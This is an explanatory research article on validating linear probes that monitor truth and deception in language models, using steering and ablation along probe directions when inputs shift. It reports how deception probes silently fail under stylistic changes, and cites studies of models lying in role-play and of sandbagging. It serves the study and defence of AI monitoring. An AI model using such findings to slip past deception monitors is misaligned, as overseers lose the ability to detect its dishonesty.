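# Steering or ablating along a probe's direction to check it on new inputs

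## What the check is and why accuracy alone may not warn in time

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a language model to estimate whether some concept is present, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true or whether the model is answering deceptively. Researchers train probes on labelled examples and hope to use them to monitor unlabelled inputs, where a probe can stop working without any visible sign. One proposed safeguard is to push the model's internal numbers along the direction the probe uses, or delete that direction, and see whether behaviour on the new inputs changes as much as it did on the old ones. If the intervention no longer affects behaviour, the probe's readings may no longer indicate whether the concept is present.

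### Probes, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector's values at a given layer are the model's activations there. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

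A linear probe scores an activation by its projection onto one learned direction, the probe direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) find this direction by logistic regression. They take the activation at the last token of each statement, subtract the training-set mean, and fit the direction so that true statements score high and false ones low. A cruder method needs no fitting and subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, which gives the difference-in-means direction.

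The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) prefer AUROC to plain accuracy because accuracy depends on a cut-off between "yes" and "no", and one chosen on familiar data may not suit new data. Both measures compare scores with labels, so "accuracy" in this section refers to both.

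Reading an activation doesn't affect the model's computation, but steering and ablation change the activation while the model runs. Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Ablation replaces h with h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to length one. This removes the part of h along the direction and keeps the rest. The later layers then compute on the altered activation, and the resulting change in the model's output is the causal effect of the intervention.

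In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) scale the steering vector so that adding it shifts the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. If the model encodes truth along that direction, adding the vector should make it label false statements as true.

The check is used under distribution shift, when new inputs differ in kind from those the probe was trained on. The tester steers or ablates along the probe's direction on familiar inputs, where labels exist and the probe works, and measures the causal effect on the model's behaviour. The tester then repeats the same intervention on the new inputs and compares the effects. The check requires an effect on the familiar inputs, because otherwise there is no effect to lose on the new ones.

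### Two silent failures

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the same form. They then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Probes in the middle layers classified negated sentences well.

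The likely cause is a feature that correlates positively with truth on plain sentences and negatively on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as an example. Adding "not" to a sentence about Beijing and China reverses its truth but leaves the two places closely associated. They measured a similar reversal in the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement, which correlates with truth at 0.85 on the city sentences and at −0.63 on their negations. Poulis and colleagues looked for the reversal inside the model. At layer 7, a direction whose relation to truth flips under negation accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations, against about 10% for a direction that tracks truth either way. By layer 12 each accounts for about a third, and in later layers the second direction accounts for more of it than the first.

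This failure is hard to notice because a probe with an AUROC of 0 still splits the statements cleanly into two groups, but with the groups swapped. Someone who had only the scores would think the probe was working.

Deception probes can fail after a change that looks even more trivial. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, notes that reported AUROCs for such probes exceed 0.96 on clean benchmarks, and tests the probes on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the best probe separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. Kumar then added a sentence to the instructions asking for answers in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, Shakespeare or a five-year-old. The probe's AUROC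 fell to 0.544 for the pirate style and 0.429 for robotic monotone, with a mean of 0.485, which is about chance.

A probe can still detect deception when the model answers in a new style, such as talking like a pirate. In a follow-up experiment, Kumar trained a probe on the same kind of clean data but at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and it kept a mean AUROC of about 0.92 across the eight styles. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean on the other four to 0.983. Kumar attributes the difference between the two probes trained on clean data to the layer. This may not be the full explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter model's score on robotic answers also rose between the experiments, from 0.542 to 0.993, with no reported change of layer. Whatever the cause, clean accuracy could not distinguish the two probes, since both were near-perfect on clean data from the same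 model, while one was useless on the new styles and the other was quite good.

### Why labels run out

The experimenters found both failures because they had labels for the new inputs. An atlas is enough to label sentences about cities, but deception is hard to label, especially in the cases a deception monitor is meant to catch.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lies, but it also writes stage directions about its own posture and gaze, which looks more like writing fiction than deceiving anyone. In another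 test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to talk it out of the role, so its false claim about its identity may have been sincere. Calling a response "deceptive" makes a claim about what the model believes and intends, and the prompt that produces the behaviour may change both.

The same difficulty is plainer in Kumar's data, where more than a third of the 27-billion-parameter model's supposedly deceptive answers contained the correct answer anyway. The probe detected these about as well as the successful lies (0.998 against 1.000), so it was apparently detecting the instruction to deceive. Kumar also tried to collect examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) from up to 2,000 questions per model, but at most one usable example per model passed the filters.

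Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple deception work on strategic deception. They do not predict that the detectors will fail.

Without further assumptions, a probe's accuracy on new inputs cannot be estimated from those inputs alone. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assume that the tester has perfect knowledge of the old inputs and their labels, and of how the new inputs are distributed. They prove that accuracy on the new inputs is identifiable only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, determines a single rule for how labels depend on the new inputs. Otherwise, different rules fit everything the tester can see, and the same classifier may do well under one and badly under another. Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not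 help, because a larger sample gives a sharper estimate of how the inputs are distributed but still cannot reveal which rule produced the labels (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

This result also applies to the causal check, because running a model with an altered activation is still a computation on the input and adds no new information about the label. The check can therefore work only by assuming that a direction's effect on behaviour and its usefulness for reading the label tend to fail together. Methods that rely on assumptions can still work well. Garg and colleagues' own label-free method, which uses a classifier's confidence, predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods across a range of realistic shifts. The causal check's usefulness depends on how well its own assumption holds.

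### Why a lost effect might be a warning

A probe trained to detect deception may instead detect something that happens to correlate with it in the training data, such as shorter answers. The probe scores well as long as the correlation holds, which may include the first few batches of new data. Its accuracy drops only when the correlation breaks, so measuring accuracy won't expose the problem until the monitor has already failed.

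A causal test has a chance of catching this sooner. If the model relies on a feature to produce its answer, changing that feature changes the answer, whereas changing a mere correlate should have little effect, or an effect unrelated to the concept. Suppose steering along the probe direction changed the model's true-or-false answers on plain sentences but does not change them on a new kind of sentence. The model is then producing its answers to the new sentences in some other way, and there is less reason to trust that the direction still represents the concept. The test requires no labels for individual inputs, only a way to observe the model's behaviour.

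Some indirect evidence suggests that causal features remain more reliable when inputs shift. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to a new input would be correct. In one task, the model says whether a price falls within a range, and the shift is as small as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method finds the part of the activations that carries a key intermediate result, copies its value from the new input into runs on familiar inputs, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Over five tasks, this method beat earlier ones by 13.84% in average AUROC on shifted inputs. The methods it beat included probes trained on activations chosen without regard to their causal role.

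That is encouraging for the general idea, but Huang and colleagues predicted the model's mistakes, not a probe's. They also searched for causally active parts of the network from the start, whereas someone with a deployed probe has to test whatever direction the probe uses. The question remains open for the two failures above. Poulis and colleagues did not study the model's outputs, so their experiment can't show whether steering along the early-layer direction would have lost its effect on negated sentences.

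### Why it might mean nothing

A probe used as a monitor only has to detect a behaviour, and its direction can do this very well without affecting what the model does, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature without changing it. Smith and colleagues allow for this possibility in deception, where the feature a detector picks up might be causally important or might be a "side product". Bajwa and Poesio treat detection and causal influence as separate questions, and for two of the three behaviours they studied, the best detector was not the direction that steered best.

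In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets, a task where we know what a model should keep track of. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth, and their correlation with the true depth weakened but stayed positive on longer and deeper sequences. Yet ablating the depth direction on harder versions of the task did not reduce accuracy, while blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut it by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who judged the depth probe by that ablation would have dismissed a partly correct reading. Other interventions showed that the depth and distance directions helped compute the same attention link, so an ablation can miss a use that a different intervention would reveal.

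In a larger model, a single probe's direction mixed features that affect the model's answers with features that mainly affect the probe's score. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into thousands of finer features. They flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers by ablating features that the probe weights heavily and the answer is also sensitive to. Ablating features that only the probe weights heavily flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. But ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's score the most. If a direction mixes features this way, a shift in the inputs could damage the part that drives behaviour but not the part that drives the probe's score, or the reverse.

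More than one direction can work for detection, so the causal test cannot confirm any one of them as the "detection direction". *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes two near-perfect detectors, built in different ways, whose directions are almost at right angles (a cosine of 0.11). Steering along one could work while steering along the other did nothing, and both would still be fine as monitors.

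The opposite mismatch also occurs, and it is more worrying for a safety check. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some middle-layer activations flips the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from them. A strong effect therefore doesn't show that a probe can read anything there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a vector that reliably shifts behaviour can be used to control the model, but that the claim that the model represents the concept along it needs further evidence, such as transfer across distributions.

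These objections are strongest when steering or ablating along the direction had little effect on familiar inputs, because then the check has no effect to compare against. If the effect was strong on familiar inputs and disappears on new ones, that change at least needs an explanation. Only experiments can show how often the explanation is that the probe has stopped working.

### Earlier, and more reliable

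"Earlier" can mean that the causal effect falls at a milder degree of shift than accuracy does. It can also mean sooner in time, because a tester can steer the model on the day new inputs arrive, while labels may take weeks or never come. This second advantage is easy to overstate, because some ways of scaling the effect also need labels for the new inputs.

An early signal can still be unreliable. An alarm that went off at every unfamiliar sentence would always be early, but it would be useless. The check can err in two ways. It gives a false alarm when the effect weakens although the probe still detects its concept correctly, and it misses a failure when the effect stays strong although the probe no longer does. Both error rates matter, and the check should be compared with what a tester could learn from a few labelled examples of the new inputs. Thirty labelled negations would have immediately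 revealed the early-layer city probe's failure. But thirty examples would hardly distinguish an AUROC of 0.90 from one of 0.85, and an independent signal would be most useful for detecting slow declines of that size.

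## Choosing the direction to test

The deployed probe's own direction is a natural choice because it determines the monitor's scores, but a direction that separates two classes well often works poorly for steering. The difference-in-means direction usually steers better, but it may be only weakly related to those scores.

### Three ways to compute a direction

With μ⁺ and μ⁻ as the mean activations of the true and false training statements, the difference-in-means direction is

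θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This formula ignores how widely the activations spread around each mean. The covariance-corrected direction takes the spread into account:

Σ⁻¹θ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary after subtracting each class's mean. Multiplying θ by Σ⁻¹ shrinks its components along directions where activations from the same class vary a lot.

Logistic regression gives the statement behind each activation x a probability of being true, σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The best w has no closed formula, so an optimiser searches for the w that minimises the average of −y log σ(w·x) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·x)), with y = 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Marks and Tegmark prove that if the classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape and the data are unlimited, the resulting w points in the corrected direction, Σ⁻¹θ. Their proof rescales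 the space until both clouds are round. The best boundary between two round clouds is perpendicular to the line joining their centres, and undoing the rescaling makes that boundary perpendicular to Σ⁻¹θ.

They also explain geometrically why this direction can differ from the truth direction. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another, and the two are not at right angles. The unrelated feature averages out of the difference in means, which therefore points along truth. But individual statements still vary in that feature, which adds noise to their scores. A classifier can remove most of this noise by tilting its direction away from the unrelated feature, but then its direction no longer matches the truth direction.

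### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth is +1 or −1 along (1, 0), with equal numbers of each. An independent feature, such as formality, lies along (0.6, 0.8) with variance 4, and each coordinate also has noise of variance 0.1. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference-in-means direction points exactly along truth. The within-class covariance matrix has diagonal entries 1.54 and 2.66 and off-diagonal entries 1.92, so the corrected direction, scaled to unit length, is about (0.81, −0.59).

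Along (1, 0), the two classes centre on ±1 with a standard deviation of 1.24, so they overlap heavily. Along the corrected direction, they centre on ±0.81, but the standard deviation is only 0.32 because this direction is almost perpendicular to the formality direction.

Suppose formality turns to (0.6, −0.8) on new inputs while truth stays the same. The table compares the two directions before and after the turn. Each push uses Marks and Tegmark's scaling, which moves the score from the false average to the true average. This is a change of 2 in truth if nothing else changes.

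| | Difference-in-means | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, old inputs | 79% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy, new inputs | 79% | 66% |
| Push on old inputs: change in truth | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| Push on old inputs: change in formality | 0 | −1.19 |
| Push on new inputs: change in truth | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Push on new inputs: change in formality | 0 | +1.19 |

On the old inputs, pushing along the corrected direction makes a false statement true and also about 0.6 of a standard deviation less formal, so either feature could be responsible if the model's answer changes. On the new inputs, the same push changes truth by only 30% as much, so the check would correctly show that the probe has failed. A tester who pushed only along the difference in means would see no change and miss the failure.

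These figures assume that later layers can separate truth from formality on both the old and the new inputs. If those layers instead keep using the same weighted sum that recovered truth on the old inputs, a given push has the same effect on the new ones, and steering along either direction would not reveal the change. The model would then also mix formality with truth. In both cases, a histogram of the corrected probe's scores would reveal the change without labels or steering, because the standard deviation within each class rises from 0.32 to 1.94.

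### How far apart the directions are in practice

The two directions in the example have a cosine of 0.81. In real cases, the cosine ranges from nearly 1 to below 0.81. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports mean cosines between logistic regression and difference-in-means directions of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model. For honesty, the mean cosines are 0.94 and 0.80, and the lower value is from the model whose honest and dishonest activations overlap more.

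The cosine between two probes' directions can mislead, however, because activations barely vary in most of their thousands of dimensions, so differences between the probes in those dimensions hardly affect their scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reweights the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which makes it the correlation between the two probes' scores. Across pairs of truth datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset classified the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

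The most direct test of the geometric argument is to vary the direction gradually. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ for a range of values of λ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ applies nearly the full covariance correction, and a very large one gives the difference in means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In all six cases, the best direction for classification had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means, but the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means.

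The researchers could predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference in means affects behaviour. The directions near the classifying end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, so most of each push was wasted. But the prediction was too low for Gemma, and for intermediate directions on sentiment in the other two models. The difference in means is usually a better direction to push along than the probe's, but it isn't always the best one.

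A deployed probe may not match the corrected formula either. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, and many directions usually separate the training data perfectly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that logistic regression then favours features with large variance, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to separate the classes. The usual penalty on large weights has the same bias. If a high-variance feature merely correlates with the label in the training data, the probe will rely on it. A tester should therefore use the deployed probe's weights rather than a direction reconstructed from the formula.

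### When the difference in means is wrong too

The geometric argument assumes that the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes. If it isn't, the difference in means also includes the feature's average difference between the classes. Suppose formality in the worked example averages +0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. The difference in means becomes (2.6, 0.8), and adding it raises formality by 1 as well as truth by 2. The corrected direction changes only slightly, to (0.82, −0.57).

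*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows the problem on ten concepts from a steering benchmark. When about 90% of the training examples came from one group of topics, the benchmark score of one mean-based steering vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so it was mostly steering towards the topic. Removing its component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, but that required topic labels.

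A comparison between plain and whitened directions can reveal some confounds without such labels. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The simplest version of the test only removes the direction of greatest within-class variation:

1. Compute the difference in means from the raw activations.
2. Subtract each class's mean, find the direction along which the remaining activations vary most, and project it out of the original activations.
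3. Compute the difference in means again and take its cosine with the first.

A low cosine means that much of the original difference lay along an axis on which members of the same class also vary widely. A confound such as topic or formality would have this effect. In the worked example, where formality is the confound, the cosine is 0.59.

But the cosine is only 0.80 in the original example, which has no confound, because truth and formality are not at right angles. A fairly low cosine is therefore a reason to investigate, and a sensible next step is to ablate both versions and see which one changes behaviour. The whitened direction is (0.8, −0.6) in both examples, almost the same as the corrected probe, so pushing along it changes formality as well as truth.

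The comparison relies on within-class variation, so it cannot detect a confound that is nearly constant within each class. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes such a confound. The models judged whether one sentence entailed or contradicted another, and the steering vector was the difference between their successes and failures on contradictions. Nearly every success was the answer "contradiction" and nearly every failure was "entailment", so the vector captured a preference between two labels. A tester who used such a vector could find a strong effect on any input, including new ones, without steering the concept. Balancing the successes and failures by class is one proposed remedy.

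### Which layer

The best layer for reading a concept may lie well after the best layer for changing it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio found that a deception probe worked best at layer 12, within the block of layers where steering worked best (11 to 15). But probes for sycophancy and for high-stakes situations worked best at layers 19 and 20, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. They chose all these layers using difference-in-means directions, so the best layers might differ somewhat for another kind of probe.

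A likely reason is that information stays in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. Sadeghi and Becker saw this pattern for truthfulness in the same model. The effect of steering on the margin between true and false answers peaked at 0.455 at layer 10 and fell to 0.011 at layer 28, yet the best direction at layer 28 still had an AUROC of 0.937. For sentiment, however, steering was as strong at layer 28 as at any other layer. They measured sentiment by the model's choice of the next word, which late layers may influence more directly.

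Steering along a truthfulness probe's direction at layer 28 would therefore have almost no effect for the tester to measure. Steering at an earlier layer restores the effect but tests a different, perhaps less general, direction. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues reversed on negated sentences in early layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false for plain and negated city sentences were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. If the tester steers earlier, recording the deployed probe's score at its own layer during the same run at least shows whether the steering affects that score.

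### Which training data

Training a probe on several domains can cancel features that correlate with truth in only some of them. For example, negation reverses the link between truth and a feature like "close association", so in a balanced mixture of plain and negated sentences, the feature's contributions to the difference in means largely cancel. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on such mixtures were more accurate on other datasets.

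Training a probe on more domains improves detection more reliably than it improves steering. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, transferred well to the others but were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. But in steering tests on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly weakened it. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The result could also reflect the choice of test, since the general probe was trained partly on sycophancy data and the questions did not involve sycophancy.

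A broad probe could still make accurate predictions in a new domain where steering along its direction has no effect. Steering along a narrow direction would probably have a clearer effect on familiar inputs, but if that effect disappears on new inputs, it may only be because they belong to another domain.

Adding more domains does not help if every statement in them is either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented places and found that common probes confidently labelled many of them true or false. Across 16 models, they also found that truth and falsehood are not encoded symmetrically in the activations, so subtracting a direction may not have the opposite effect to adding it.

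### What to test

The practical rule is to test both the deployed probe's own direction and a difference-in-means direction from the same training data, layer and token position. A result for one does not carry over to the other. Only the probe's own direction bears directly on the monitor's scores. The difference-in-means direction usually has a stronger effect and is less likely to change unrelated features, provided the classes are well balanced.

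Many probes standardise each activation coordinate before applying their weights. For these probes, the tester must divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to get the direction in the original activation space.

The tester also needs to check the sign of the effect on familiar inputs. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept correctly but, when added to the activations, make later layers represent the concept as absent. The tester can still use such a direction if its reversed effect is consistent, because the test looks for a difference between the effect on new inputs and the effect on familiar ones.

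Sometimes the difference-in-means direction will have an effect on familiar inputs when the probe's direction has none. The tester can still track the difference-in-means direction, but if its effect disappears on new inputs, that is evidence about how the model uses the concept and doesn't show whether the probe still detects the concept.

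## Intervening along the direction

A tester can change an activation along the chosen direction in four common ways: adding to its component along that direction, removing that component, reflecting it, or replacing it with the component from another input. All four leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They differ only in how far they move the activation along the direction, which explains much of what each one can show.

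### The four operations

Let u be the direction scaled to length one and μ be the mean activation over the probe's training data. The component c = (h − μ)·u measures how far an activation h lies from μ along u.

| Operation | New activation | New component |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αu | c + α |
| Removing | h − cu | 0 |
| Reflecting | h − 2cu | −c |
| Swapping | h + (c′ − c)u | c′, from another input |

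Adding gives every input the same push. Removing gives every input the average component, so the probe scores them all the same.

The ablation formula given earlier, h − (h·u)u, sets the raw component h·u to zero instead of to its average. Suppose false statements average 10 along the direction and true ones 12. Moving a typical statement to the overall average of 11 shifts it by 1, but moving it to zero shifts it by 10 or more, to a value that no statement has. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that setting the component to zero may move activations to a point that isn't meaningful, and reports that doing so made one model produce nonsense.

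Reflecting an activation through the mean gives a typical true statement the component of a typical false one along the direction, and vice versa. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this on models they had trained to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Reflecting along difference-in-means directions changed the answers much more than reflecting along logistic-regression directions. But the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where the difference-in-means probes generalized best to shifted inputs. In early layers, reflecting along any direction reduced accuracy to chance, probably because it produced activations unlike the model's normal ones. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects through the origin instead of the mean. This preserves the activation's length, but it would send a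 component of 10 to −10, so it has the same problem as setting components to zero.

Swapping is easiest to see with a concept that takes many values, such as birth year. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, take one prompt about a person born in the 1920s and another about someone born in the 1980s, and copy the second prompt's component along the probe's direction into the first prompt's activation. If the model stores birth year along that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The copied value occurred naturally in some input, so a swap can't push the component to an extreme. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this operation as "directional activation patching".

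### Sufficiency and necessity

Adding to the component along the direction can show that this change is sufficient to alter the model's behaviour, but the model may not normally use the direction at all. Removal tests whether it does by giving every input the same component. If behaviour changes, it depended on how the component differed between inputs.

Swapping the component along a truth direction between two statements can test sufficiency or necessity, depending on which statement it is copied from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes this distinction for activation patching in general. Copying a true statement's component into a false statement tests sufficiency. Copying a false statement's component into a true one tests necessity, meaning whether the model needed the original component to keep its answer.

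Removing a component, like adding one, pushes the activation along u, but the size of the push depends on the input and is usually small. If the later layers respond linearly, so that moving an activation a distance d along u changes the output by kd, then adding changes the output by kα and removing changes it by −kc. For example, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 48 attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens). The best strength was 15 standard deviations, whereas removing a component moves a typical input by about one.

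When steering along a direction works well but ablating it has no effect, the model may respond only weakly to the direction, and the steering may have worked because the added vector was very large. A monitor measures the natural variation along the direction, so interventions of a similar size are more relevant to it.

Removing a direction can also fail to show that the model uses it, as happened in the bracket-closing models. The model may carry the same information along another direction, or later layers may compensate for the loss. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds and removes refusal directions to test whether they are relevant, but doesn't claim that refusal works through them.

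### Calibrating the push

A push of length 5 might be huge for one direction and trivial for another, which is why Marks and Tegmark scale the push v to the gap between the classes' average probe scores. For a probe with weights w, this means finding the k for which w·(μ⁻ + kw) = w·μ⁺. With θ again as the difference in means, the solution is

v = kw = (w·θ / w·w) w = (θ·u)u

The calibrated push is the part of the difference in means that lies along the probe's direction. For a difference-in-means probe, it is the whole difference, θ. For any other probe, it is shorter than the difference in means.

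Now suppose the later layers read the concept through a weighted sum r·h, and the output rises in proportion to that sum. The natural gap between the classes is then r·θ and the push changes the sum by r·v, so the normalised indirect effect (NIE), the share of the gap that the push closes, is

NIE = r·v / r·θ = cos(r, u) × cos(θ, u) / cos(r, θ)

If the model reads the concept exactly along the probe's weights, r points along u and the NIE is 1. The output then depends on the activation only through the probe's score, so a push in any direction that moves the score across the class gap also moves the output across it. An NIE far below 1 therefore means the model reads the concept differently from the probe, or its response isn't linear.

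The shortfall can be large even when the probe is highly accurate. If the model reads along the difference in means, the formula reduces to the square of the cosine between θ and u. In the earlier example with truth and formality, this cosine was 0.81, so the push would close 66% of the gap. For Sadeghi and Becker's accurate classifying directions, it would close only 6 to 21%.

A push along the difference in means, however, closes the whole gap for any r, because r·θ / r·θ is always 1. Its high NIE on familiar inputs therefore comes partly from how NIE is defined, and is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has a special "truth direction" there.

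Marks and Tegmark's results fit this picture, at least in the smaller model. They trained probes on sentences about cities and used them to push false statements about Spanish words towards truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, the NIE was 0.77 for the difference in means and 0.13 for logistic regression, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap nearly disappeared (0.58 against 0.55), and when they pushed true statements towards falsehood, logistic regression did better, at 0.99 against 0.89. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, closely replicated the difference-in-means experiment with training on plain and negated city sentences. It got NIEs of 0.88 and 0.98 for the two directions of push, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original.

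In the worst case, intervening along a probe's direction has no effect. Emneby and colleagues fitted a regression probe for birth year to Llama-2-7B without any penalty on large weights. Swapping the component along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as without the intervention. A probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained specifically to change the output. Without a penalty, the fit puts large weights on directions along which activations barely vary, so a tiny movement along them changes the probe's score without affecting the model's output. Yet when fitted on 80% of the people, the unpenalised probe explained roughly 62% of the variance in birth year for the rest. They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention. Their theory covers probes for numerical quantities, and they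 leave the logistic case to future work.

### Which tokens, which layers, how strong

The push has to reach the activations that carry the concept. Marks and Tegmark found these by taking two prompts that differed in one word, such as "Toronto is in Canada" and "Chicago is in Canada", and copying whole activations from the true prompt into the false one, one token and one layer at a time. Copying changed the answer at three groups of positions. They applied the push to the group at the statement's last word and closing punctuation, where the model seems to summarise the whole statement.

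When the model judges a longer text, the tester should steer only the tokens of that text. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer the worked examples or the final question in their prompts, because the model reads its answer off the transcript from those last positions. When the model wrote its own reply, they steered every token in the prompt and the reply.

Both teams pushed at several layers. These pushes accumulate in the residual stream, so pushing at five consecutive layers can move the activation by several class gaps. The calculation above is exact only for a push at one layer, and repeated pushes make an NIE of 0.13 look even weaker. The test also requires running the later layers on the altered activation. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes a probe's direction but passes the result straight to the output step, so it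 misses any effect that depends on later layers.

Bajwa and Poesio tested strengths from −2 to +2, where 1 is one class gap. On honest transcripts like those in the training data, the difference-in-means direction behaved as expected, with a deception NIE of −0.23 at −2 and +1.53 at +2. Negative strengths can lower the NIE only slightly because the transcripts are already honest. The logistic-regression direction gave +0.37 at −2 and +0.13 at +2. When steering in either direction makes the model more likely to output "deceptive", it is probably disrupting the model's judgement instead of changing the concept. Testing only positive strengths would have shown a small but apparently genuine effect.

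Testing both classes also matters. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a push that makes the model more accurate when the right answer is 1 and less accurate when it is 0, while the opposite push does the reverse. A truth feature could produce this pattern, but so could a preference for one answer. One way to distinguish them is to ask unrelated yes-or-no questions under the same push and check whether those answers also shift.

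### Controls

A strong enough push in any direction will change what a model does, so the tester needs to compare the direction being tested with random directions at the same strength. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the result of this comparison depended on the strength used. On prompts where a model sometimes made things up, an AI judge gave it an average fabrication score of 6.2 without steering. A push of −1 along one deception direction lowered the score to 1.3, below the range of 4.1 to 10.5 for six random directions. A push of −1.5 lowered it only to 3.7, which was within the random range of 3.1 to 11.8.

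Random directions are a fairly weak control, because many of them lie where activations barely vary and may have little effect on the model's output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two stricter controls. The first recalculates the direction after randomly swapping the labels within about half the training pairs. The second scales a random push until it disturbs next-word predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero.

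Removing a random direction is a very weak control for removing the probe's direction, because it changes almost nothing. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. A better control is to remove the direction of an unrelated concept, such as sentiment when testing truth, provided that activations vary about as much along it as along the probe's direction. Adding the unrelated concept's direction is also a useful control for adding the probe's direction, since the model does respond to it.

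The tester must also check that the model still writes coherent text, because steering can raise the behaviour score while making the text incoherent. When Bajwa and Poesio steered by one class gap along a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an AI judge's sycophancy score rose from about 1 to 9.71 out of 10, but coherence was only 2.88, compared with 9.67 at half that strength.

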